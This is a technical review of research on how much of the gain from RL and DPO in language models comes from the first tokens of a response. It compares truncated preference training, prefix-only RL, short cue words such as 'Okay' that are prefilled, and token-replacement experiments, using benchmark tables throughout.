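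A weakness of DPO might also explain why truncation does no harm. In the workshop version of their study, Xuan Qi and colleagues acknowledge that DPO may be unable to learn much beyond the first positions even when it has the full text. A theorem that Lyu and colleagues developed for safety training predicts the same. If so, the later tokens could matter to people even though they add little to training.

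The evaluation has a related problem, because a language model judged the DPO results without human raters. The researchers note that formatting, length and even emojis can influence such judgments. If the judge favors responses with attractive openings, training on the starts of responses will raise the score even if the rest doesn't improve. The researchers warn that truncated training may improve metric scores while moving models further from human values.

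### Giving early tokens more weight

In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) kept the full responses but multiplied the log-ratio of the token at position $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the weight halves every 34 tokens. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, trained on its own responses with $\beta = 0.1$ except where noted.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
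|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 44.1% |
| DPO | 53.4% | 56.7% |
| DPO with $\beta = 0.01$ | 57.1% | 65.2% |
| Early tokens only, with a hard cut-off | 54.7% | 57.4% |
| Decaying weights, $\gamma = 0.98$ | 59.7% | 66.4% |
| Growing weights, $\gamma = 1.01$ | 48.1% | 43.7% |

The hard cut-off, which is closest to truncation, was only slightly better than ordinary DPO. Decaying weights did much better. Human raters also preferred the answers from decaying weights to those from ordinary DPO, by 116 to 48 with 36 ties on AlpacaEval 2 and by 107 to 31 with 62 ties on Arena-Hard.

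Much of this gain may have little to do with the order of the response tokens. Lowering $\beta$ alone, which lets the model move further from its reference, produced 8.5 of the 9.7 points gained on Arena-Hard and more than half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. The decaying weights have a similar effect because Shao and colleagues count positions from the start of the prompt. After a 100-token prompt, the first response token has a weight of $0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$, which amounts to lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.013 for the whole response. Counting from the start of the response gave worse results.

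The poor results with growing weights fit this explanation too. At $\gamma = 1.01$, a token 500 positions from the start of the prompt has a weight of about 145. Such a large weight acts like a very large $\beta$ and keeps the model close to its reference, and the scores were close to those before training. For the other two models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-NeMo, lowering $\beta$ closed less than half of the gap on AlpacaEval 2, so the emphasis on early tokens probably helped as well.

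### Selecting tokens by content

*ConfPO* (2025) uses the model's confidence, rather than token position, to choose which tokens count towards the preference loss, on the grounds that training on all tokens equally adds noise. If so, truncation may help because it discards some uninformative tokens, and a better selection method could keep useful tokens from the whole response.

*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares common and less common tokens. When the researchers deleted the common tokens, a reward model scoring the remaining text still matched human preferences 61.4% of the time. The common tokens alone contained much less of the preference signal. Deleting words, like truncation, also makes a text shorter and less coherent, so for DPO the researchers kept the common tokens in the text and excluded them only from the loss.

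The important tokens can also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) measures how far DPO has shifted each token's probability, and finds limited overlap between the most-shifted tokens early in training and those late in training. A fixed cut-off can't adapt to this, so *Se-DPO* periodically recalculates each token's weight.

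## Reinforcement learning restricted to the first tokens

To find out where RL's gains in mathematics come from, Rocha Filho and colleagues used RL to optimise only the first $k$ tokens of each solution, usually 32, and had an unchanged model write the rest. With Qwen2.5-7B, this recovered about 7 of the 10 points that full RL gained.

### Two ways to choose the opening

Rocha Filho and colleagues started from earlier evidence that RL concentrates a model on the style of solution that was already its most accurate. The first few tokens of an answer often determine its style. For example, an answer that starts with "## Step 1: To find" continues as a step-by-step solution, and one that starts with "def solve():" continues as a program.

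**Prefix Clustering** looks for a single good opening and involves no training:

1. The model answers the training questions, and the software keeps the first 16 tokens of each answer.
2. A standard grouping algorithm, k-means, sorts these openings into five or six clusters, which yield a handful of candidate openings.
3. The model answers the training questions again with each candidate prefilled.
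4. The candidate with the highest average accuracy becomes the opening for every test question.

**Prefix-RL** lets the opening vary with the question. A separate small model, which Rocha Filho and colleagues call the adapter, learns to write openings for a larger target model from the same family. The adapter has 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and the target 7 to 72 billion. Training repeats four steps:

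1. The adapter reads a question and samples eight openings of $k$ tokens.
2. The target model continues each opening to a complete solution.
3. A program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.
4. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm that limits the size of each update, adjusts the adapter's weights. The target's weights never change.

The main results use $k = 32$, while the example in the published code, *Prefix-RL*, uses 64.

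### Why freezing the continuation helps

Let $s(x, c)$ be the probability that the target model solves question $x$ after opening $c$. The adapter $g_\theta$ learns to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \sum_c g_\theta(c \mid x)\, s(x, c).$$

The weights $\theta$ appear only in the first factor, so training can do nothing except shift probability from some openings to others. A model that trains on its own openings is different, because its accuracy after an opening also depends on the weights being trained:

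$$\nabla_\theta \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x)\, s_\theta(x, c) = \sum_c s_\theta(x,c)\, \nabla_\theta p_\theta(c \mid x) + \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x)\, \nabla_\theta s_\theta(x, c).$$

A truncated loss leaves out the second sum, but each update still changes $s_\theta$, so the results of SAFEPATH and of distillation on openings were hard to interpret. With a frozen target, the second sum is zero, so any gain must come from the text of the opening.

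That text could still contain part of the solution, since thirty-two tokens are enough to restate a question and set up a first equation. But the adapter is much smaller than the target, so it probably can't supply much mathematics the target lacks. Rocha Filho and colleagues also had a trained copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write openings for the original. Full RL did better, but the openings recovered most of its gain.

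### Gains and costs

The table shows accuracy on four sets of maths problems. The Llama model stores its weights in 8-bit form to save memory, which makes it difficult to train directly.

| Target model | Method | MATH-500 | AIME | AMC23 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 67.4 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 19.1 |
| | Prefix Clustering | 59.4 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 29.4 |
| | Prefix-RL | 74.4 | 25.8 | 50.0 | 22.4 |
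| | RL on all tokens with LoRA | 70.2 | 24.4 | 36.2 | 20.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 8-bit | None | 62.0 | 32.8 | 45.0 | 29.0 |
| | Prefix-RL | 67.8 | 49.1 | 46.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 82.0 | 41.1 | 56.9 | 23.1 |
| | Prefix-RL | 84.0 | 40.6 | 66.6 | 29.0 |

Prefix-RL improved 11 of these 12 scores. The largest gain was 16.3 points, for Llama on AIME. Little of it depended on adapting the opening to the question, because a fixed opening from Prefix Clustering gained 15.2 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed opening lowered the MATH-500 score by 8 points but raised the Minerva score by 10.3, three times Prefix-RL's gain there. An opening that helps one model or set of problems can therefore hurt another.

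According to Rocha Filho and colleagues, the gains were 2 to 25 times the standard deviation between training runs, and they carried over to physics problems. Openings of 4 to 64 tokens helped fairly consistently. A single token was too short and lowered scores on tasks unlike the training problems.

The lead over LoRA is less informative because LoRA's settings may have been poor. LoRA gained only 2.8 points on MATH-500, while full RL gained 10.

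A recovery rate of about 70% also doesn't mean that 70% of what the model learned from full RL concerned openings. The adapter may have found openings that full RL didn't, and full RL may have improved continuations, with gains that overlap those from a better opening. A more direct test is to have the fully trained model write the opening and the original model continue it, as Wang and colleagues did with Olmo. In their abstract, Rocha Filho and colleagues conclude only that "at least some" of RL's gains come from favouring a better solution strategy, although in their conference slides they attribute much of the gain to it.

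Prefix-RL uses much less compute than full RL to update weights. Rocha Filho and colleagues estimate this compute at about $C N_t R T$ for full RL and $C N_a R k$ for Prefix-RL, where $N_t$ and $N_a$ are the parameter counts of the target and adapter, $R$ is the number of sampled responses, $T$ is their length in tokens, $k$ is the prefix length and $C$ is a constant. For a 72-billion-parameter target, a 1.5-billion-parameter adapter and a 32-token prefix, the ratio is $48\,T/32$, so their figure of about 3,000 corresponds to responses of 2,000 tokens.

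However, the target still has to generate every complete solution during training, as in ordinary RL. For a 70-billion-parameter model, Prefix-RL needed 8 GPUs instead of 32, and 4 of those 8 ran the target. Users also have to run both models after training.

### Updating a model's own first tokens

Two other methods apply the truncated update to the model itself. Both build on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each question and gives response $i$ the advantage

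$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward. Every token in the response gets the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the tokens more probable and a negative one makes them less probable.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed progressive prefix-token policy optimization (PPPO) in *Well Begun, Half Done*. PPPO initially trains the model on only the first 15% of each response, and adds another 5% whenever accuracy on held-out questions stops rising, up to 35%. To score an opening, PPPO has the model continue it eight more times. The reward is the number of correct answers among these eight continuations and the original response.

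These openings are far longer than Prefix-RL's. In a 6,000-token response, 15% is 900 tokens and 35% is 2,100, which is enough to contain real progress or serious errors. When Sun and colleagues had models continue from the first 15% of correct solutions, accuracy rose by up to 20.2 points. It fell by up to 27.5 points when the models continued from the first 15% of incorrect solutions, and adding "wait" or "however" to these incorrect starts recovered at most 9.2 points. Ji and colleagues had found almost no such difference over the first 16 tokens, which suggests that PPPO trains on much of the reasoning as well as on how it begins.

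The table shows average accuracy on five maths and science benchmarks. DAPO is an improved version of GRPO.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | DAPO | DAPO, most uncertain 20% of tokens | PPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.1 | 43.9 | 46.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0 | 60.4 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.7 | 64.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 74.3 |

PPPO beat DAPO by about 5 points on average with each model. The headline gain of 18.02 points is larger because it is measured against the untrained Qwen3-4B on a single test, AIME 2025, where PPPO beat DAPO by 11.4 points.

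An ablation suggests that restricting training to early tokens did not produce this lead. With one sample per opening as the reward, PPPO averaged 60.5% on Qwen3-4B, about the same as GRPO and almost 4 points below DAPO. With eight continuations, it averaged 69.4%. The reward is in effect an estimate of $s(x, c)$. If the true value is 0.5, the standard error is 0.5 with one sample and about 0.17 with nine. Sun and colleagues didn't test whether the more precise reward would help as much when training on all tokens or only later ones.

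In one test, a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, continued openings taken from Qwen3-4B. Openings from before PPPO training helped it little and lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025, while openings from after training raised its accuracy by up to 9 points. So PPPO improved the openings themselves, though the test doesn't show whether DAPO would have improved them as much.

### Half of the response under GRPO

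*BPPO* contains a simpler comparison that changes only which tokens GRPO trains on, not the sampling or rewards. The first-$n$ rule limits the update to the first $n$ tokens of each response, where $n$ is half the average response length. The table gives average accuracy over three training runs with 16 responses per question.

| Model and task | Untrained | GRPO, all tokens | GRPO, first $n$ tokens | Recovery rate |
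|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 23.6 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 33.1 | 46.0 | 46.4 | 103% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, Geo3K (geometry with diagrams) | 31.8 | 48.9 | 48.0 | 95% |

Training on the first half of each response was practically enough in all three cases, but it was only 6% to 8% faster. The full BPPO method reached speedups of up to 6.08 times, mostly by updating on two responses per question, the shortest correct and the shortest incorrect. Using these two responses also accounts for most of the 44% to 51% reduction in response length at this group size.

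Training on much shorter openings gave lower accuracy. When the researchers varied how much of the model's own response the full method trained on, accuracy rose quickly between the first 5% and the first 25% of tokens, and slowly after that. GSM8K responses averaged roughly 150 to 260 tokens, so 5% is about 8 to 13 tokens.

No experiment updates only the last half of the tokens, or a random half. GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so many different subsets might work equally well. The DAPO runs in Sun and colleagues' comparison suggest this, since updating only the most uncertain 20% of tokens, wherever they fell, matched updating all of them. Full recovery from updating only the first half therefore shows that training could skip the later tokens, but not that the first half works better than other subsets would.

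### A bonus for later tokens

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, compared emphasis on early and late tokens directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on all tokens and enlarged the advantage at some positions:

$$A'_t = A_t + \operatorname{sign}(A_t)\,\gamma\,\sigma(d\, r_t).$$

Here $r_t$ increases with the token's relative position in the response, $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus, and $d$ is $1$ to favour late tokens or $-1$ to favour early ones. Favouring late tokens gave higher accuracy on AIME 2024 and 2025 than either ordinary GRPO or favouring early tokens.

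This is surprising because the same study found that early tokens influenced the outcome more than later ones. Deng and colleagues replaced uncertain tokens with the model's next most likely choice and generated 32 continuations of each version. Replacing tokens in the first fifth of a response changed accuracy considerably, while replacing them in the last fifth hardly changed it.

As Deng and colleagues suggest, response length may explain part of the training result. Models averaged 904 tokens per response when the bonus favoured early tokens and 1,146 when it favoured late ones, and longer reasoning often helps on competition problems.

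The final method gave a modest benefit. It used a smaller bonus, applied for 100 steps starting at step 200, when accuracy had levelled off. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 44.2% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. AMC23 alone accounted for about 1 point of Qwen2.5-7B's average gain, and that model's AIME 2024 score fell.

The published formula for the final method is also puzzling. It sets $r_t = 15(l_t + 0.5)$, where $l_t$ runs from 0 at the start of the response to 1 at the end. The bonus would then be within 0.1% of its maximum at every position, so it wouldn't favour late tokens. With $l_t - 0.5$ instead, the bonus would switch on around the middle of the response, which is presumably the intended behaviour.

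### The first token by itself

In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, Kim and No (2026) forced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to start its GSM8K answers with each of its 20 most likely first tokens. Accuracy fell only from 87.7% with the most likely token to 85.4% with the twentieth, although their average probabilities were 65.3% and about 0.0013%. Other Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with up to 72 billion parameters, showed similar patterns.

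GRPO training nonetheless made the top token steadily more probable. Kim and No point out that GRPO rewards a generic first word as much as the steps that solve the problem, and that a common first word appears in more successful responses. But it also appears in more unsuccessful ones. If $p(f)$ is the probability of first token $f$, $s(f)$ the accuracy after it and $m$ the average accuracy, the basic policy gradient with respect to that token's logit is

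$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_f} \sum_{f'} p(f')\, s(f') = p(f)\,\big(s(f) - m\big).$$

This is zero if every first token leads to the same accuracy, even if some tokens are more common than others. The sharpening must have another cause, such as the top token's slightly higher accuracy, chance drift between updates, or a side effect of training on later tokens.

Training the first token directly seems to matter little for accuracy. When Kim and No left it out of the loss, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 84.6% on GSM8K, compared with 84.5% for ordinary GRPO.

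Changing which first tokens the model *samples* during training helped more. For each question, the method, REFT, randomly picks four of the 20 most likely first tokens and divides the sampled responses equally among them. REFT raised the score to 86.3%, or to 85.8% when the loss excluded the first token, so the benefit came mainly from learning to continue a wider range of openings. Applying the same procedure to the second token instead gave 85.3%.

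REFT's larger gains are less certain. REFT raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score on four harder maths tests from 37.6% to 43.8%, but eight additional correct answers on the small AIME and AMC tests account for 5.8 of those 6.2 points.

### Opening length, model and stage of training

Most of the disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments changed. After a first token such as "Let" or "To", a model can still choose nearly any strategy, so Kim and No's flat accuracies don't contradict the gains from 32-token openings. Rocha Filho and colleagues' own single-token results also support this explanation.

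The benefit of RL on the first tokens also depends on the model. Kim and No compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B on GSM8K. The base model spread its probability over more first tokens, and its accuracy was lower after the less likely ones. The tuned model put nearly all its probability on one token, although it was about as accurate after the others. Tuning apparently made the model less dependent on how it starts, so RL on the opening has less room to improve it. This may also explain why Ji and colleagues, who tested tuned models, found the first 16 tokens of correct and incorrect solutions equally good.

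Deng and colleagues measured the value of *extra* emphasis in a model already being trained on every token. Late in such a run, RL may have settled how responses begin, and the remaining errors may come later in the response. Their result is compatible with large gains from training on the opening tokens early in a run, but it is evidence against training only on those tokens for the whole run.

RL also struggles to learn openings that the model rarely writes, because each update in the policy gradient above is proportional to $p(f)$. The same holds if $f$ stands for a longer opening. If an opening would raise accuracy by 40 points but the model writes it once in 100,000 responses, RL will almost never sample or reinforce it. Someone who already knows the opening can prefill it instead.

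## Two fixed opening tokens compared with a full reinforcement learning run

RL can easily reinforce an opening that a base model already writes fairly often. Wang and colleagues searched for such openings and prefilled them. For Olmo-3-7B, they found a period and blank line followed by "Okay", which took the model slightly past its RL-trained counterpart on MATH-500. For Qwen3-14B, they found "Alright" and a comma, which raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, the same as after RL. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, also from October 2026, Zhang, Lu and colleagues made Qwen3-4B start with "Alright" on harder competition problems, which recovered only about a third of the gain from RL.

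### Finding an opening without answer labels

Wang and colleagues call an effective opening a cue. Their search needs maths problems but no correct answers:

1. The software collects the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the base model is most likely to write, averaged over 100 problems.
2. With each opening prefilled, the model answers 30 problems 16 times each.
3. For every problem, the software calculates how often each final answer $a$ appears, which gives a distribution $\hat p_c(a \mid x)$ for opening $c$.
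4. It picks the opening after which the answers agree most, as measured by their average entropy:

$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{30} \sum_x H\big(\hat p_c(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The entropy is 0 bits if all 16 answers are the same and 1 bit if they split evenly between two. For Olmo, it averaged 0.44 bits with the chosen cue and 1.46 bits without one.

The method assumes that correct answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. It would fail if an opening led the model to repeat the same mistake. It could also favour an opening after which the model never gives an answer, because the software counts all missing answers as the same answer. Wang and colleagues therefore discard openings whose rate of missing answers is more than 10 points above the rate without a cue.

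For Olmo, agreement predicted accuracy well. When the researchers scored 500 two-token openings on MATH-500, the chosen cue ranked eighth with 77.3%, and the best reached 78.4%. The search used 9,600 sampled answers, while one of their 300-step RL runs used 153,600.

Randomly chosen tokens don't have the same effect. Five random pairs scored between 27.0% and 42.3%, at best barely above the base model's 41.5% in that test. A prompt optimiser that did have access to the correct answers found the opening "Let's analyze the problem carefully", which raised Olmo's score to only 67.0%.

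Either part of Olmo's cue was enough by itself. The period and blank line gave 76.6%, and "Okay" without them gave 74.9%. But the average probability that the model writes "Okay" directly after the prompt is only about 1 in 77,000, so RL would be unlikely to discover it there. After the blank line, "Okay" is the most likely next token.

### What RL adds to the cue

RL raised the probability of Olmo's cue from 0.14 to 0.65 and that of Qwen3-14B's cue from 0.04 to 0.58. The KL divergence between the base and RL-trained models peaked within the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards.

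The next table shows how well Olmo's base and RL-trained versions performed when each continued openings written by the other. Each opening ended two tokens after the first blank line.

| Opening written by | Continuation written by | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |

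The base model did at least as well as the RL-trained model after the same openings, so on these problems it could continue well without RL. The opposite swap is harder to interpret because a base-model response may already contain a wrong answer before its first blank line, which leaves the RL-trained model little to improve.

The researchers also ran RL with the cue prefilled in every response and left the cue out of the loss, so training could improve only the continuation. Before any training, prefilling the cue matched the accuracy that ordinary RL reached after about 100 steps for Olmo and 50 for Qwen3-14B. Training with the prefilled cue then raised accuracy only slightly in both models.

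Results on other benchmarks are more mixed. The table compares the base models with RL-trained versions, with and without the cue. Olmo's developer released the RL-trained version of Olmo, and Wang and colleagues trained the one for Qwen.

| Model and benchmark | Base | Base with cue | RL | RL with cue | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 75.3 | 109% |
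| Olmo-3-7B, AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 69.8 | 81% |
| Olmo-3-7B, OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 42.2 | 70% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 34.4 | 49% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 28.8 | 60% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 | 87.5 | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, AMC 23 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 | 71.6 | 103% |
| Qwen3-14B, OlympiadBench | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 | 52.6 | 106% |
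| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 29.6 | 121% |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2025 | 7.6 | 21.3 | 21.9 | 23.2 | 96% |

For Olmo, the cue recovered the whole gain from RL on MATH-500 but only about half of it on AIME 2024. When both versions of Olmo started with the same two-token cue, the RL-trained one scored 11 points higher on AIME 2024 and 6 points higher on both AIME 2025 and the 300 problems from OlympiadBench. RL had therefore improved how Olmo continues its responses on hard problems, but not on MATH-500. The two versions of Qwen3-14B scored about the same on every benchmark when both had the cue.

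The cues also transferred to programming in some cases. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Olmo's maths cue raised its accuracy from 50.2% to 69.8%, just above the RL-trained model's 68.5%. Qwen3-14B's maths cue lowered that model's accuracy from 86.3% to 82.6%.

### Response length and position

Response length alone does not seem to explain why the cue helps. Olmo's average response grew from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens with the cue, but some other openings led to responses twice as long as the cue's and scored below the base model without any opening.

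Wang and colleagues also cut all the responses off at the same length and graded what was left. With the cue, Olmo was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up, and it matched the accuracy of the RL-trained model with about half as many tokens. Without the cue, Olmo had to take the most common of nine answers to each problem to match a single response with the cue, and this used 6.7 times as many tokens.

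The cue helps only when it comes early. When the researchers inserted "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph, Olmo scored 69% to 71%. When they inserted it at the start of the third to sixth paragraph, Olmo scored 23% to 30%, below the 38% it scored with no insertion. By the third paragraph the model is often already following a particular format or solution, so inserting "Okay" may disrupt the response more than it helps.

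### Turning "chicken" into a cue

"Okay" has no mathematical content, so its effect presumably comes from the training texts that contain it. In Olmo's mid-training data, a smaller and more selective collection used after the main pretraining, 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". This is only a correlation, but Olmo's developer has published the data and intermediate checkpoints, so Wang and colleagues could change the data and repeat the training.

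They started from the last pretraining checkpoint and trained on three versions of a 10-billion-token mix, with the same settings and order of documents:

- The **base mix** was the original text.
- In the **rename mix**, they replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" everywhere.
- In the **redirect mix**, they also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," at the start of paragraphs in short question-and-answer documents.

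The table shows accuracy on MATH-500. Each word follows a period and a blank line.

| Prefilled word | Base mix | Rename mix | Redirect mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |
| "Hmm" | 30.4% | 37.5% | 40.2% |

After training on the base mix, the model responded to "Chicken" by making up a problem about chicken nuggets. After training on the rename mix, it followed "Chicken" with phrases such as "let's see" and solved the given problem. It still used "chicken" for the bird or the food in ordinary sentences. After training on the redirect mix, "Okay" made the model write a new question, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

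These results show that training data can give a word this effect or take it away, whatever the word means. The rename mix contained the same reasoning traces as the base mix, so the edit changed which word leads into reasoning without adding reasoning examples.

How often a word opens these traces doesn't fully explain its effect. "Hmm" opens only 13 of 148,607 traces, yet it worked about as well as "Okay". "Okay" kept its effect even after the researchers removed it from the mid-training data. "Okay" already raised accuracy at the end of pretraining, so the model had probably learned part of the association from ordinary text. The model may also treat similar words alike, which would explain the result for "Hmm", but Wang and colleagues didn't test this directly.

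As a side effect, the rename mix raised accuracy without any cue by about 10 points, perhaps because the model started more responses with a solution and fewer with a bare answer. This is small compared with the rise from 2.4% to 37.2%. The effect also held when the researchers applied the rename to the full 100-billion-token mix, where "Chicken" gave 76.9%, compared with 18.2% for the model trained on the unedited data.

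SmolLM3-3B, another open model, behaved similarly. When reasoning traces made up 10% of its training tokens, renaming raised accuracy with "Chicken" from 1.4% to 25.8%. Redirecting "Okay" lowered accuracy to 2.4% when "Okay" followed a blank line, but accuracy was still 25.0% when it followed the tag that opens the reasoning section in SmolLM3's training traces. What the model learns is therefore tied to the combination of the word and its position.

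An instruction in the prompt can work the same way. The researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training data and tested both phrases in the prompt, with nothing prefilled. The MATH-500 score with "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6.4% to 16.5%, slightly above the 14.9% with "Think step by step". Both scores are low because the model was trained on only a tenth of the usual mid-training data.

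### Models for which a cue does little

The search found no useful cue for Llama-3.1-8B. With the prompt that worked for Olmo, 94% of this model's responses had no recognisable answer, and none of the openings tested raised its accuracy above 2%. The opening with the most consistent "answers" was the end-of-text token. The safeguard against missing answers couldn't reject it, because it only rejects openings that raise the missing-answer rate by more than 10 points, and a rate of 94% can rise by at most 6.

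With four worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 18.7%, and every opening tested lowered the score. Wang and colleagues note that other researchers have also found limited gains from RL on Llama models. They suggest that Llama may have seen less reasoning text in a form that a short opening could bring out. Nobody can repeat the chicken experiment on Llama's training data, because the data aren't public.

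Cues also do little for models that already start well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics, gained only 2 to 3 points from its best openings. The score of the fully tuned Olmo-3-7B-Instruct rose from 92.1% to 93.7%.

### One word on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base directly with GRPO. They then sampled 16 responses from each version of the model for each of the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The RL-trained model usually begins with "Alright, I have this problem", so they prefilled the base model's responses with the start of that sentence.

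| Method | pass@1 | Recovery rate | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00% | – | 30.00% |
| "Alright" | 13.23% | 35% | 35.00% |
| "Alright, I" | 11.61% | 17% | 35.00% |
| "Alright", then the base model's top token where the models disagree | 14.74% | 51% | 36.67% |
| RL-REPLACE | 18.44% | 90.5% | 43.33% |
| RL-trained model | 19.32% | 100% | 40.00% |

The recovery rate for "Alright" is

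$$R = \frac{13.23 - 10.00}{19.32 - 10.00} = \frac{3.23}{9.32} \approx 35\%.$$

This recovery rate is imprecise because the base model's score varied between runs, from about 8.2% to 10.26%. If the other scores stay the same, the recovery rate is 45% with the lower base score and 33% with the higher one. Adding ", I" halved the recovery rate, although those tokens also come from the RL-trained model's usual opening. The two versions differ by only 31 correct responses out of 1,920, so part of that drop may be chance.

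### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

To find out where the rest of the gain comes from, Zhang and colleagues let the RL-trained model step in throughout the response. Their method, RL-REPLACE, repeats three steps for every token:

1. Both models read the same text, and the software notes each one's most probable next token.
2. If the two tokens are the same, the base model samples the next token as usual.
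3. If they differ, the response gets the RL-trained model's most probable token.

Unlike Nudging, RL-REPLACE takes its tokens from the base model's own RL-trained version, as *Sparse but Critical* does.

The models differed at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 tokens per response. Using the RL-trained model's token at those positions recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the method recovered 107% of the gain for Qwen3-4B, 89% for Qwen3-8B and 87% for Llama-3.2-3B.

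RL-REPLACE began every AIME response with "Alright", so comparing it with prefilling "Alright" shows how much the later replacements add. They raised accuracy by another 5.2 points (confidence interval 3.1 to 7.6). Replacements were most frequent in the first tenth of the response, at 6.0% of tokens, but the rate never fell below 3.1%.

At a disagreement, RL-REPLACE stops sampling and uses the RL-trained model's token. Sampling could cause errors where the base model is unsure, and some of the benefit might come from taking a model's top choice instead. So Zhang and colleagues ran a control with the same opening and rule for finding disagreements, but inserted the *base* model's most probable token. This scored 14.74%, 1.5 points above the opening alone and 3.7 points below RL-REPLACE. Most of the gain beyond the opening therefore depends on which tokens the RL-trained model prefers.

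Zhang and colleagues tested the later replacements only in responses that began with "Alright", so the 35% for the opening and the 56% for everything after it aren't separate shares of the gain.

One AIME problem shows how a later token can matter. It asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation with two families of solutions. In an RL-REPLACE response, the model counted 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other, for a total of 118. The base model's next token would have started a new heading, but the RL-trained model's was "Wait". The base model then wrote most of a check itself, noticed that it had counted one pair twice, and gave the correct answer, 117.

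Simply inserting "Wait" doesn't have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues forced the word wherever the base model began a heading after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.5%. In 38 successful responses to problems the base model had failed 16 times, about three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, much less conspicuous than "Wait".

Despite their apparent conflict, these findings and the small KL divergence that Wang and colleagues measured after the opening can both hold, because that measurement was averaged over many responses at each position. If the top token changes at only one position in 25, and at different positions in different responses, the average can stay low even though some of those changes decide the answer.

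### With 256 attempts

RL often makes a model's responses more alike, which helps on a single attempt but can hurt over many attempts. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured pass@256, the share of problems a model solves at least once in 256 attempts. The base and RL-trained versions of Qwen3-4B scored 61.6% and 61.4%, so RL's large advantage on a single attempt disappeared.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports the same conclusion for a smaller model. After RL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong with greedy decoding. With 64 sampled answers per problem, the base model solved each of the 29 at least once.

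RL-REPLACE reached 67.5% at 256 attempts, 6.1 points above the RL-trained model (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0). It also led the base model, but the confidence interval for that lead just includes zero. Using the RL-trained model for 92% of the attempts and the base model for the rest gave 61.5%, so mixing the models within a response did better than mixing whole responses.

A likely reason is that RL-REPLACE preserves more of the base model's variety than the RL-trained model does. Across 16 responses to a problem, the base model wrote an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), compared with 9.7 for RL-REPLACE and 3.2 for the RL-trained model. RL-REPLACE's responses soon diverged even with a fixed first word.

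The comparison has two weaknesses. RL-REPLACE has to run both models for every token, so equal numbers of attempts don't use equal computation. And because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model given 256 attempts may sometimes reach the right one through faulty reasoning.

### Why the recovery rates differ

Wang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B, so the two studies can be compared on the same base model. In the table, Wang and colleagues' AIME scores for the base model and for RL come from different prompts, because they didn't report both under one suitable prompt. Zhang and colleagues report the opening's effect on AIME only for all four years combined.

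| Qwen3-4B | Base | Base with cue | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Wang and colleagues | 54.9 | 71.5 | 75.4 |
| MATH-500, Zhang and colleagues | 71.1 | – | 84.4 |
| AIME 2024, Wang and colleagues | 2.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| AIME 2024, Zhang and colleagues | 12.5 | – | 23.1 |
| AIME 2025, Wang and colleagues | 1.5 | 10.3 | 11.2 |
| AIME 2025, Zhang and colleagues | 9.8 | – | 22.9 |

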